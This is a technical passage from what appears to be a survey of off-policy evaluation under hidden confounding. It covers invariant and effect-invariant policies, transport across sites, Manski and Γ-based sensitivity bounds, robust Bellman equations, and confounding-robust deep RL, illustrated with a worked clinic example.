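*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses data from several environments to find rules that avoid such failures. It considers single decisions made by a policy that used only recorded variables, so the action is not confounded. The hidden variable instead links a recorded characteristic, such as the marker, to the reward. The distribution of recorded and hidden characteristics may differ between environments, but the equation for the reward must stay the same. Without hidden variables, pooling all the data and using every characteristic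 would be optimal.

A set of characteristics is invariant if, under a policy that uses only this set, the distribution of the reward given the set is the same in all environments. In the example, the marker is not invariant, but the empty set is, because severe cases are equally common at the three hospitals.

The test for invariance has to account for how the recorded policy chose treatments. If doctors treated patients with the marker more often, recovery rates would differ between hospitals A and B even though the empty set is invariant. The algorithm therefore resamples the records so that they resemble data from a policy that ignores the marker. The resampling probabilities are based on the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the recorded policy's. The algorithm then fits one prediction model to all the environments and tests whether the model's errors differ between them.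 It repeats this for every set of characteristics, learns the best policy for each set that passes, and chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward.

This works only if the observed environments vary enough that any set invariant in them is also invariant in the new ones. If all the data came from hospitals with the same laboratory test, the marker would pass the invariance test and the policy could fail at hospital B. The method also assumes that real differences do not cancel out and make a set look invariant.

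Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment, including unseen ones, as the best policy that ignores all characteristics. Under two further conditions, it also has the highest worst-case value of any policy. Every hidden variable must affect the reward directly, and each environment must have a counterpart like hospital C, where the recorded characteristics have the same distribution but the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden variables. If no such hospital exists, ignoring the marker may lower the policy's value unnecessarily.

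In simulations, they learned policies from 10,000 observations and tested them in new environments that differed from the training data to varying degrees. The invariant policy's worst losses stayed limited, unlike those of a policy that used all the characteristics. The test rejected non-invariant sets more reliably when the same number of observations came from more environments.

They also studied doses of warfarin in data on 5,700 patients from 21 research groups, which they clustered into four environments that roughly correspond to continents. When trained on three environments and tested on the fourth, the invariant method performed about as well as methods that ignored differences between environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues then hid two genetic factors and added an artificial predictor whose relationship to these factors varied between environments. This time the invariant method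 did better in most test environments. In one, it failed to exclude the artificial predictor, possibly because the three training environments did not differ enough. These results show that the method can help when such a predictor exists, but not that the original data contained one.

### When only the treatment effect stays the same

Hospitals may also differ in ways that affect all their patients. If better nursing at one hospital raises every patient's chance of recovery by 0.10, recovery rates there differ from those elsewhere, so no set is invariant in the sense above. The treatment effect is still the same across hospitals, which is enough to choose between treatments.

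Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, define a set of characteristics S as effect-invariant if

E_e[Y | do(a), x_S] − E_e[Y | do(a₀), x_S]

is the same in every environment e, where a₀ is a baseline treatment and x_S stands for the values of the characteristics in S. Equivalently, the expected outcome is the sum of one term that depends on the treatment and x_S and another that depends on the environment and x_S. The second term does not affect the choice of treatment, so the analyst needs no outcomes from the new environment. But this only gives the difference in value between two policies there, not the value of either.

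The guarantees resemble the earlier ones. If effect-invariance extends from the observed environments to the new one, the best effect-invariant policy does at least as well there as any fixed treatment. It also has the highest possible worst-case gain over the baseline if, in at least one environment with the same distribution of characteristics, using the remaining characteristics would not improve the choice of treatment.

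One test for effect-invariance fits a linear model of the treatment effect and checks whether its coefficients differ between environments. A more flexible test computes a doubly robust estimate of the effect for each patient and checks whether these estimates depend on the environment. In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 observations, both tests rejected the truly invariant set about 5% of the time, as intended, except that the linear test rejected it too often when the true effect was non-linear.

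The main application is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggested walks to its users. The app decided at random whether to send each suggestion, so its records are the kind a deployed policy produces. Saengkyongam and colleagues treated each of 27 users as an environment, with an average of 160 decisions per user, and measured steps over the 30 minutes after each decision. No set of characteristics passed the test for full invariance, but five passed the test for effect-invariance. Those five used combinations of the time of day, the user's location and recent variation in step counts. All the sets that included how often the person used the app clearly failed.

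They then left out each user in turn, learned a policy from the others, and tested it in a simulator fitted to the omitted user's data. The effect-invariant policy outperformed a policy that used all the characteristics for 17 of the 27 users (p = 0.008), although the average improvement was slight. The p-value probably overstates the evidence because its calculation assumes that the 27 comparisons are independent, when any two of the learned policies shared 25 of their 26 training users. The simulator also assumed the same linear form for the treatment effect as the learning method.

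Effect-invariance can also help when a small sample with outcomes is available from the new environment. At hospitals A and B, the average effect of treatment is 0.10, and half of the patients have the marker. A new hospital with the same average effect and the same share of patients with the marker would need to estimate only how the effect differs between patients with and without the marker. If the effect were −0.02 in patients with the marker, it would have to be 0.22 in the others. For the general case, Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the effect is the sum of a contribution from the invariant characteristics and a contribution from the other characteristics, and they fit only the second contribution to the new sample.

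### Combining parts of the answer from different places

Whereas invariance methods test which relationships are stable, transport methods start from a causal diagram that marks each equation that may differ between places. Suppose that in a trial at the original clinic, treatment cured 80% of mild and 40% of severe cases, and the clinic wants to predict the value of treating everybody in a town where 30% of patients are severely ill. If the two places differ only in how common severe illness is, that value is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68.

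Liao and colleagues point out that when only the mix of patients changes, the best action for each kind of patient stays the same. This holds only if the policy can use all the relevant information about each patient. If treatment helps severe cases by 0.30 and harms mild ones by 0.10, a clinic that can't observe severity should treat everybody when half of its patients are severe cases. It should treat nobody when only 20% are, because the average effect is then −0.02.

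Sometimes no single place resembles the target, but data from several places can be combined to evaluate a policy there. In the clinic with the unreliable pharmacy, 90% of patients with a prescription receive the drug. Patients recover with probability 0.65 if they receive it and 0.40 if they don't, so prescribing to everybody has a value of 0.625. Hospital D's patients respond to the drug in the same way, but its pharmacy supplies only 60% of prescriptions, so the policy's value there is 0.55. Hospital E's pharmacy is as reliable as the clinic's, but better nursing raises all its recovery rates by 0.10, so the value there is 0.725. Neither hospital's value matches the clinic's, but combining D's recovery rates with E's supply rate gives the correct 0.625.

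Liao and colleagues derive the general formula with the do-calculus. An asterisk marks the target, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two sources:

P*(y | do(a))

= Σ_m P*(y | m, do(a)) P*(m | do(a)) (total probability)

= Σ_m P*(y | do(m), do(a)) P*(m | do(a)) (no hidden cause links the mediator and the outcome once the action is set)

= Σ_m P₁(y | do(m), do(a)) P₂(m | do(a)) (each source shares the relevant equation with the target)

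A similar formula applies when the linking variable is one the action does not affect, such as severity. For more complicated diagrams, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues finds a transport formula whenever the available distributions allow one and otherwise reports failure.

Both factors still contain do, so if hidden causes influenced the decisions at the two sources, the analyst has to identify each factor from confounded records. Liao and colleagues use two auxiliary variables, Z₁ and Z₂, and recorded characteristics X:

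E₁[h₁(M, A, X) − Y | Z₁, Z₂] = 0

E₂[h₂(Z₂, A, X) − h₁(M, A, X) | Z₁, A, X] = 0

The first equation uses Z₁ and Z₂ as instruments to find h₁, the average reward after setting both the action and the mediator. The second uses them as proxies for the hidden cause of the action and the mediator, as in the bridge equations for persistent confounders. Averaging h₂(Z₂, a, X) over Z₂ at the second source gives the target's expected reward under do(a) for each value of X.

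The assumptions are strong, since the reward must equal a function of the mediator, action and X plus a separate noise term, so hidden causes cannot change the effect of treatment. The instruments must also distinguish between all functions of these three variables. Instruments assigned by coin toss without regard to X don't meet this condition when X varies, because they contain no information about X. Conditioning the first equation on X as well would avoid this problem.

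The last step is to choose a policy pessimistically, as Fu and colleagues do with instruments. For single decisions and linear models with a fixed number of features, Liao and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The bound also depends on how well the sources cover the situations that matter in the target. Their version for confounded Markov decision processes assumes linear models and Gaussian noise, and assembles the rewards and transitions at each step in a similar way. They suggest influenza control as an application, where data might come from the same strain in other regions and from related strains in the target region. Their numerical experiments support the method but do not test whether two real sources share the equations marked as shared in the diagram.

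### What a perfect trial leaves open

A trial of unlimited size at the original clinic would establish that 60% of patients recover with treatment and 40% without it. It would not establish how many patients recover because of treatment. If a share q of patients would recover either way, then 0.60 − q would recover only if treated and 0.40 − q only if untreated. Any q between 0 and 0.40 fits the trial. These are the two extremes:

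| Recover either way | Only if treated | Only if untreated | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The difference does not matter for deciding whether to treat everybody or nobody, since the values are 0.60 and 0.40 in both rows. It matters for what Parbhoo and colleagues call retrospective evaluation, such as estimating whether a particular patient would have survived on a different medication. Off-policy evaluation normally concerns new patients, whose background variables are drawn afresh, whereas retrospective evaluation keeps the background variables of the patient concerned. The analyst first updates the distribution of these variables using everything that happened to the patient, then replaces the policy and recalculates the outcome. This requires knowing how the background variables enter the equations, which even a perfect experiment does not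 reveal.

Some retrospective questions about groups have exact answers. If x is the rate at which the clinic's treated patients would have recovered without treatment, the log and the trial together give 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5x = 0.40, so x = 0.28. Their actual recovery rate was 0.48. But for an individual treated patient who recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without treatment could be anything from 42% to 100%.

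Better records can narrow such ranges. Patients who benefit, meaning those who recover only if treated, are logged either as treated and recovered or as untreated and not recovered. Each of these groups makes up 24% of patients, which lowers the upper limit on the share who benefit from 60% to 48%. Recording severity in the trial would lower it to 40%. If we assume that treatment never prevents a recovery, the share is exactly 20%, and the probability that a treated patient who recovered benefited from treatment is 42%. A trial could refute this assumption by finding a group in which treatment lowers the recovery rate, but it could never confirm it, because we cannot observe both outcomes for the same patient.

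## What can be said when no route to an exact value is credible

Suppose the first clinic has only its log of treatments and recoveries, with no severity score, mediator, instrument or proxy, and will not run a trial. The analyst cannot compute the exact value of a new policy, but can still compute an interval that must contain it.

### Bounds without assumptions

Half of the clinic's patients received treatment, and 48% of those treated recovered. Their outcomes would have been the same if the clinic had treated everybody. The other half's recovery rate under treatment is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The value of treating everybody is therefore between 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.74. The same reasoning puts the value of treating nobody between 0.26 and 0.76. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990. They require only consistency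 and an outcome with known limits.

Each interval is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive the action, so the bounds are narrow for actions that doctors nearly always take. But they can never show that treating everybody is better than treating nobody, because the lower limit for treating everybody is at most the share of patients who received treatment, and the upper limit for treating nobody is at least that share. In the clinic, the effect of treatment could be anything from −0.52 to 0.48.

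An instrument narrows these intervals, as the reminder did. Without one, the analyst has to restrict the hidden variable itself.

### Limiting how far the hidden variable shifts the odds

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) calls policy choice based on assumption-free bounds highly conservative, because it ignores what the records show about how doctors select patients. The paper adopts a sensitivity model instead, which limits how strongly the hidden variable may influence decisions. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same model to sequences. For a number Γ ≥ 1, it requires

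1/Γ ≤ [ b(a | s, u) / (1 − b(a | s, u)) ] / [ b(a | s) / (1 − b(a | s)) ] ≤ Γ

The fraction compares the odds of an action when the hidden variable equals u with its overall odds in state s. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the clinic, the overall odds of treatment are 1, the odds for severe cases are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the odds for mild cases are 1/4. The clinic therefore satisfies the model with Γ = 4.

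The next step turns this into a limit on weights. The analyst does not know the weight that would remove the confounding, b(a | s) / b(a | s, u), but the model implies that it lies between

α = b(a | s) + (1 − b(a | s)) / Γ and β = b(a | s) + (1 − b(a | s)) Γ

which are 0.625 and 2.5 in the clinic. The weights of all treated patients must also average 1.

The value of treating everybody is lowest when every treated patient who recovered has the smallest weight, 0.625. The weighted recovery rate is then 0.625 × 0.48 = 0.30. The other 52% of treated patients need a weight of 0.70 / 0.52 = 1.35 to bring the average to 1, which is below the maximum of 2.5. The value is highest when the patients who did not recover have the smallest weight, and it is then 1 − 0.625 × 0.52 = 0.675. For treating nobody, the limits are 0.625 × 0.52 = 0.325 and 1 − 0.625 × 0.48 = 0.70.

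| Γ | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.30 to 0.675 | 0.325 to 0.70 |
| No limit | 0.24 to 0.74 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| True value | 0.60 | 0.40 |

At Γ = 4 we still cannot rank the two policies from the records. A better calculation would not help, because a clinic at the unfavourable end of the range could exist. In one such clinic, 30% of patients recover whether or not they are treated, and doctors treat 80% of them. Another 30% never recover, and doctors treat 20% of them. The remaining 40% recover only if untreated, and doctors treat half of them. This clinic satisfies Γ = 4 and produces the same log, but treating everybody has a value of 0.30 and treating nobody has a value of 0.70.

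Both intervals contain the 50% recovery rate that the doctors already achieve, so there are no grounds in the log for replacing their practice with either policy. A cautious analyst might still choose the policy with the higher lower limit, which here is the wrong choice. That policy is to treat nobody, and its lower limit guarantees only that at least 32.5% of patients would recover.

### Why repeated confounding is worse

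The uncertain weights multiply over several decisions. With ten visits and Γ = 4, a patient's total weight can be wrong by any factor between about 0.009 (0.625^10) and about 9,500 (2.5^10). Kallus and Zhou call an analysis that allows for every combination of these errors across visits "exponentially conservative".

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this danger with a small example. A hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays fixed throughout. The outcome is good only when U = 1, whatever actions are taken, but action 1 is also slightly more likely at every step when U = 1. If its probability is 0.59 when U = 1 and 0.41 when U = 0, then 97% of the people who take action 1 ten times in a row have the good outcome, compared with 3% of those who never take it. The true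 value is 0.5 both for the policy of always taking action 1 and for the policy of never taking it.

There are two main ways to avoid this explosion. Namkoong and colleagues let the hidden cause persist and affect everything that follows, but assume it influences only one decision, at a known step. Kallus and Zhou allow hidden causes to influence every decision, but require confounding to be memoryless.

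### One confounded decision

Namkoong and colleagues measure confounding on a different scale. Their Γ compares the odds of an action at two values of the hidden variable, whereas the earlier measure compares the odds at one value with the overall odds. The original clinic has Γ = 4 / (1/4) = 16, so the numbers in this part are not comparable with those above.

Their method separates the patients who received action a at the confounded step from those who did not. For the first group, the outcomes under a are on record. For the second, the distribution of outcomes under a may differ from the recorded one, but the ratio between the two distributions can vary by at most a factor of Γ. The lowest possible average for the second group, κ, comes from a regression that minimises a lopsided squared error, in which outcomes below the prediction count Γ times as much as outcomes above it. In the clinic,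 κ for treatment solves

16 × 0.52 × κ = 0.48 × (1 − κ)

and equals 0.055. The lower limit for treating everybody is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.055 = 0.27. This is below the earlier 0.30 because a factor of 16 between any two hidden values permits everything that Γ = 4 permits on the other scale, and more. Ordinary importance weights handle the unconfounded decisions. A simpler bound divides every positive reward by Γ and multiplies every negative one by it, which would give only 0.03 in the clinic.

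The sepsis simulation has 1,440 patient states, eight combinations of treatments and at most five steps, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. One policy gives antibiotics at admission and the other withholds them; both then choose the best treatment. Only the first decision is confounded. Giving antibiotics is better, but the standard estimate exaggerates the benefit.

The autism simulation, based on a randomised trial, concerns children who speak very little. An adaptive policy starts with language therapy and adds a speech-generating device after twelve weeks for children who respond slowly. The alternative uses the device from the start. The outcome is the average number of utterances, and the only confounded decision is whether to add the device. The adaptive policy is truly better in one version of the simulation and truly worse in another. In the version where it is worse,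 the standard estimate still ranks it first, even when confounding is mild (Γ = 2), but the lower bound at Γ = 2 does not support that ranking.

The next table shows the value of Γ at which the bounds stop supporting a true conclusion.

| Simulation | Γ that generated the data | Regression method | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: antibiotics are better | 5 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Autism: adaptive policy is better | 2 | 4.2 | Already fails at 2 |
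| Autism: same conclusion, no hidden confounding | 1 | 2.78 | 1.32 |

In the sepsis simulation, an analyst who allowed for Γ = 6, only slightly more than the true value, would have reached no conclusion. The simulations also do not test the assumption that only one decision is confounded, because Namkoong and colleagues built them to satisfy it. They argue that the assumption is reasonable for sepsis because emergency patients often arrive without records, whereas later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. But one of their examples of a hidden cause is undiagnosed heart failure, which doctors may well respond to later in the stay too. Allowing even two to five confounded decisions would lead to a non-convex optimisation problem that their method cannot solve. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few histories match the new policy, whatever the confounding.

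### Robust Bellman equations

Under memoryless confounding, the analyst can find the worst case one step at a time. With two actions and a reward that depends only on the recorded state and action, the lower limit satisfies a robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) min_g Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) g(s') [ r(s, a) + γV(s') ]

For each state and action, the weights g(s') must lie between α and β, and their average under P(s' | s, a) must be 1. The lowest weighted average outcome they allow is α times the ordinary average plus (1 − α) times the average over the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes. Among the clinic's treated patients, the worst fifth all fail to recover, so the formula gives 0.625 × 0.48 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.30, as before. Bruns-Smith and Zhou build their robust version of fitted-Q iteration on conditional quantiles, which mark where the worst outcomes begin, and add a correction that makes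 the bound less sensitive to errors in estimating those quantiles.

Suppose the clinic sees each patient twice, severity is drawn independently at each visit, and doctors treat 80% of severe and 20% of mild cases both times. The recorded state S2 is 1 if the patient has a fever at the second visit, which happens with probability 0.5 − 0.2A1 + 0.2U1. Recovery has probability 0.6 + 0.2A2 − 0.4U2 − 0.2S2. In the log, 48% of patients treated at the second visit recover if they have no fever and 28% if they do. The worst case multiplies these rates by 0.625, giving lower limits of 0.30 and 0.175. After treatment at the first visit, 54% of patients have no fever, and the worst case reduces this share to 0.625 × 0.54 = 0.34. The lower limit for always treating is therefore 0.34 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.175 = 0.22.

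| Assumptions | Always treat | Never treat |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes may persist, no Γ | 0.10 to 0.85 | 0.10 to 0.85 |
| Memoryless confounding, no Γ | 0.17 to 0.72 | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| Memoryless confounding, Γ = 4 | 0.22 to 0.64 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| True value | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Assuming memorylessness narrows the intervals even without a limit on Γ. In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) consider, for each state and action, every distribution of the next state that agrees with the records of patients who received the action, leaving the next states of the other patients unrestricted. They then combine the steps by backward induction. They prove that the resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that some model consistent with the records and assumptions attains each limit. They require the hidden variable to be independent of the current state as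 well as the past, which is slightly stricter than ordinary memorylessness. They treat the distribution of the records as known, so their theory does not yet account for sampling error.

Alvarez and Ferrando explain that the bounds of Bruns-Smith and Zhou, which use Γ, are sharp with two actions but can be too wide with more. The recursion computes the worst case separately for each action. With three or more actions, these worst cases may require treatment probabilities that do not add up to one, so no single behaviour policy could produce them all.

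Sharp bounds still widen with the number of steps. Suppose doctors treat half of the patients who are well, 95% of treated patients are still well at the next visit, and nobody who falls ill recovers. With Γ = 2, the probability of staying well under treatment lies between 0.925 and 0.9625. Under a policy of always treating, the expected number of visits in good health is between 6.7 and 8.2 over ten visits and between 9.7 and 13.7 over twenty. The interval for twenty visits is about a hundred times as wide as the interval for one, because each error in the chance of falling ill also affects all later visits. Kausik and colleagues prove that for Γ = 1 + ε and H steps, the gap between the lower limit and the truth is at most of order εH². They also search for a single worst set of transition probabilities that applies at every step, instead of a new worst set at each step. The resulting lower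 limit is at least as tight as the stepwise one, and it was tighter in some of their tests.

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) reports the same widening in simulations with Γ = 1.5, 2 and 10. The gap between the lower limits and the value without confounding grew with the horizon, even though the limits become provably tight.

For processes without a fixed end, Kallus and Zhou bound the long-run average reward. They use the balance condition for w(s), the ratio of the time the target policy spends in state s to the time the behaviour policy spends there. The condition involves the unknown weights, so many functions w may satisfy it. For any candidate w, a linear program checks whether some permitted weights make the condition hold. The bounds are the lowest and highest rewards among the candidates that pass, and Kallus and Zhou prove them sharp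 under their assumptions. Finding these extremes is hard, and for larger problems they rely on gradient descent. If it stops at a local optimum, the reported interval is too narrow and may exclude the true value.

In a two-state test with true value 1.5, Kallus and Zhou's interval contained the truth at Γ = 3 for every transition model they tried. The simulated behaviour policy took each action with probability 1/4 or 3/4, so 3 was the correct limit. But in the 2022 comparison, their bounds were much looser than those from the robust Bellman equation at the same Γ, probably because the robust equation makes the weights average 1 within every state and action, while Kallus and Zhou impose a condition that pools the preceding states.

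Kallus and Zhou's assumption does not in general cover a hidden cause fixed at the start, such as socioeconomic status, although they say it does. For example, if treatment keeps frail patients out of hospital and makes no difference to other patients, a change of policy alters time in hospital only for the frail, so the ratio w depends on frailty.

### Causal Bellman bounds and deep learning

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use bounds without Γ to learn policies from images. Their causal Bellman equation gives a lower limit on the value of the best policy:

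Q(s, a) = b(a | s) [ r̃(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_a' Q(s', a') ] + (1 − b(a | s)) [ r_min + γ min_s' max_a' Q(s', a') ]

The first bracket uses the recorded average reward r̃ and the recorded transitions. The second covers cases where the behaviour policy chose a different action, and assigns them the lowest possible reward followed by the worst possible state. For a single decision in the clinic, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.24, which is Manski's lower limit.

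Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a neural network on this equation. At each recorded step, an ordinary deep Q-network updates only the value of the logged action, while Causal-DQN updates the values of all actions. It uses the observed reward and next state for the logged action and the worst case for the others. It estimates the worst state by sampling states at random and keeping the one with the lowest value, so it can miss the true minimum.

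Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on twelve Atari games. A strong player that saw the whole screen supplied the data, while the learner saw a screen with some areas masked. In Pong, for example, the mask hid the opponent. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the strong player scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04, while ordinary networks trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.09 and 0.10. Causal-DQN beat the strong player in seven games.

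These large gains are weak evidence about confounding. An ordinary network that played the masked games itself, and so had unconfounded data, averaged only 0.13. Li and colleagues note that it usually began to improve after three million steps, but the comparison stopped at one million, so much of the advantage may come from faster learning. The theory assumes the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step, but an opponent's position in Pong carries over between frames, so the guarantee does not cover that case. The scores measure how well the policies play, not whether the bounds hold.

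### Using bounds to shorten an experiment

Even wide bounds can save effort if an experiment is going to follow. Suppose doctors give drug A to 90% of patients, of whom 80% recover, and drug B to the rest, of whom 50% recover. Without any assumption about hidden causes, the recovery rate would be between 0.72 and 0.82 if everybody received A, and between 0.05 and 0.95 if everybody received B. A trial would need about 270 patients on A to produce a 95% confidence interval as narrow as the bounds for A, so the hospital can assign most trial patients to B. In the original clinic, where the bounds are 0.24 and 0.74, a trial would need only about 15 patients to produce an equally narrow interval.

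Namkoong and colleagues consider assumption-free bounds too conservative for evaluating policies from a log alone. A wide interval is less of a problem when an experiment will follow, because the new data can narrow it. This is the reasoning behind Zhang and Bareinboim's algorithm for combining a confounded log with new episodes.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use an upper limit on the value of each state as a guide for exploration. They obtain it by replacing the worst case in the causal Bellman equation with the best case. If φ(s) is this upper limit, the learner receives the modified reward

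r + γφ(s') − φ(s)

which encourages moves towards promising states. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −φ(s_1), which is the same for every policy. The best policy under the modified reward is therefore also the best under the original one. This protects the learner against errors in φ, which can slow learning but cannot change which policy is optimal. The protection is important because the neural version makes several approximations. It averages over recorded actions instead of maximising, for instance, so φ may not be a true upper limit.

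Juliani and colleagues hid one or more measurements from simulated robots in 18 tasks. They scored each method relative to a standard learner, soft actor-critic, that lacked the same measurements. Their method averaged 1.29, compared with 0.85 and 0.96 for two shaping methods that ignore confounding. Its interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results, was lower, at 1.09. When a one-legged hopping robot could not sense its thigh angle, the return rose from 1,450 to 2,762, though both figures varied widely between runs. When the same robot lacked four position measurements, the method did not help (305 against 304), and in one task with a four-legged robot it did worse than the standard learner.

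A learner with a recurrent network, which retains information from past observations, had the highest mean, 1.93, but an interquartile mean of 0.88. It did far better on some tasks and failed on others. On a running robot with its forward velocity hidden, it scored 7,939, compared with 1,103 for the causal method. A learner with memory can solve this kind of problem directly by inferring velocity from successive positions, which are unavailable to a bound that uses only the current state.

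### Choosing Γ

A log of single decisions contains no information about Γ, so the clinic's records are compatible with Γ = 1 and with any larger value. Critics therefore object that the choice of Γ is arbitrary, and that an analyst can make an interval as wide or as narrow as they like.

Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing Γ by consulting the doctors who made the decisions, and regard the model's simplicity as an advantage here. If doctors would treat half of the patients with a given chart, Γ = 4 means that unrecorded information could put a patient's probability of treatment anywhere between 20% and 80%. If they would treat 90%, the range is 69% to 97%. Doctors may find such percentages easier to judge than odds ratios.

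The analyst can interpret Γ by comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones. If the clinic's doctors treat 60% of older patients and 40% of younger ones, age shifts the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, so Γ = 1.5 can be described as a hidden variable that influences treatment as much as age does. But the hidden variable may be much stronger than any recorded one, as it is in this clinic, where the intervals for Γ = 1.5 contain neither of the true values.

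Most analysts report the largest Γ at which the conclusion holds, rather than choosing a single value. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) summarises its sensitivity analysis this way, and Namkoong and colleagues call the threshold design sensitivity. In the clinic, the apparent finding that treatment is harmful holds only up to Γ = 1.08. A hidden variable that moved the treatment rate from 50% to 52% could overturn it, so the finding is unreliable.

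This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, since readers with different views about confounding can all use the same number. Someone still has to judge whether a threshold of 5.6 is high. Thresholds are also easy to compare wrongly, because the same clinic has Γ = 4 on one scale and 16 on the other, and a fixed Γ allows more total error in a process with more confounded steps. Γ limits only the hidden variable's influence on decisions, so a variable that strongly affects treatment but barely affects recovery requires a large Γ and produces a wide interval, even though it causes little bias.

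Economists disagree about whether such a parameter needs a concrete meaning. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026), some think it is enough to ask how far the basic model might be false, for whatever reason. Others follow James Heckman, who argued in 2000 that sensitivity analyses would have more influence if they rested on explicit economic models. The second view seems more useful for policy evaluation, because a hospital can investigate a named cause, such as undiagnosed heart failure, and perhaps start recording it. Alvarez and Ferrando avoid Γ by restricting how long a hidden cause lasts instead of how strong it is. This makes their intervals wider, and their assumption fails for chronic frailty.

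A small trial can show that a chosen Γ is too low. If the clinic treated a random group of patients and found a recovery rate of 0.60, with little sampling error, that result would rule out every Γ below 1.86, because for those values the interval for treating everybody would end below 0.60. The trial could not establish an upper limit on Γ. Severity has Γ = 4 in this clinic, but a hidden variable with a smaller Γ and a closer link to recovery could have produced the same trial result and the same log.
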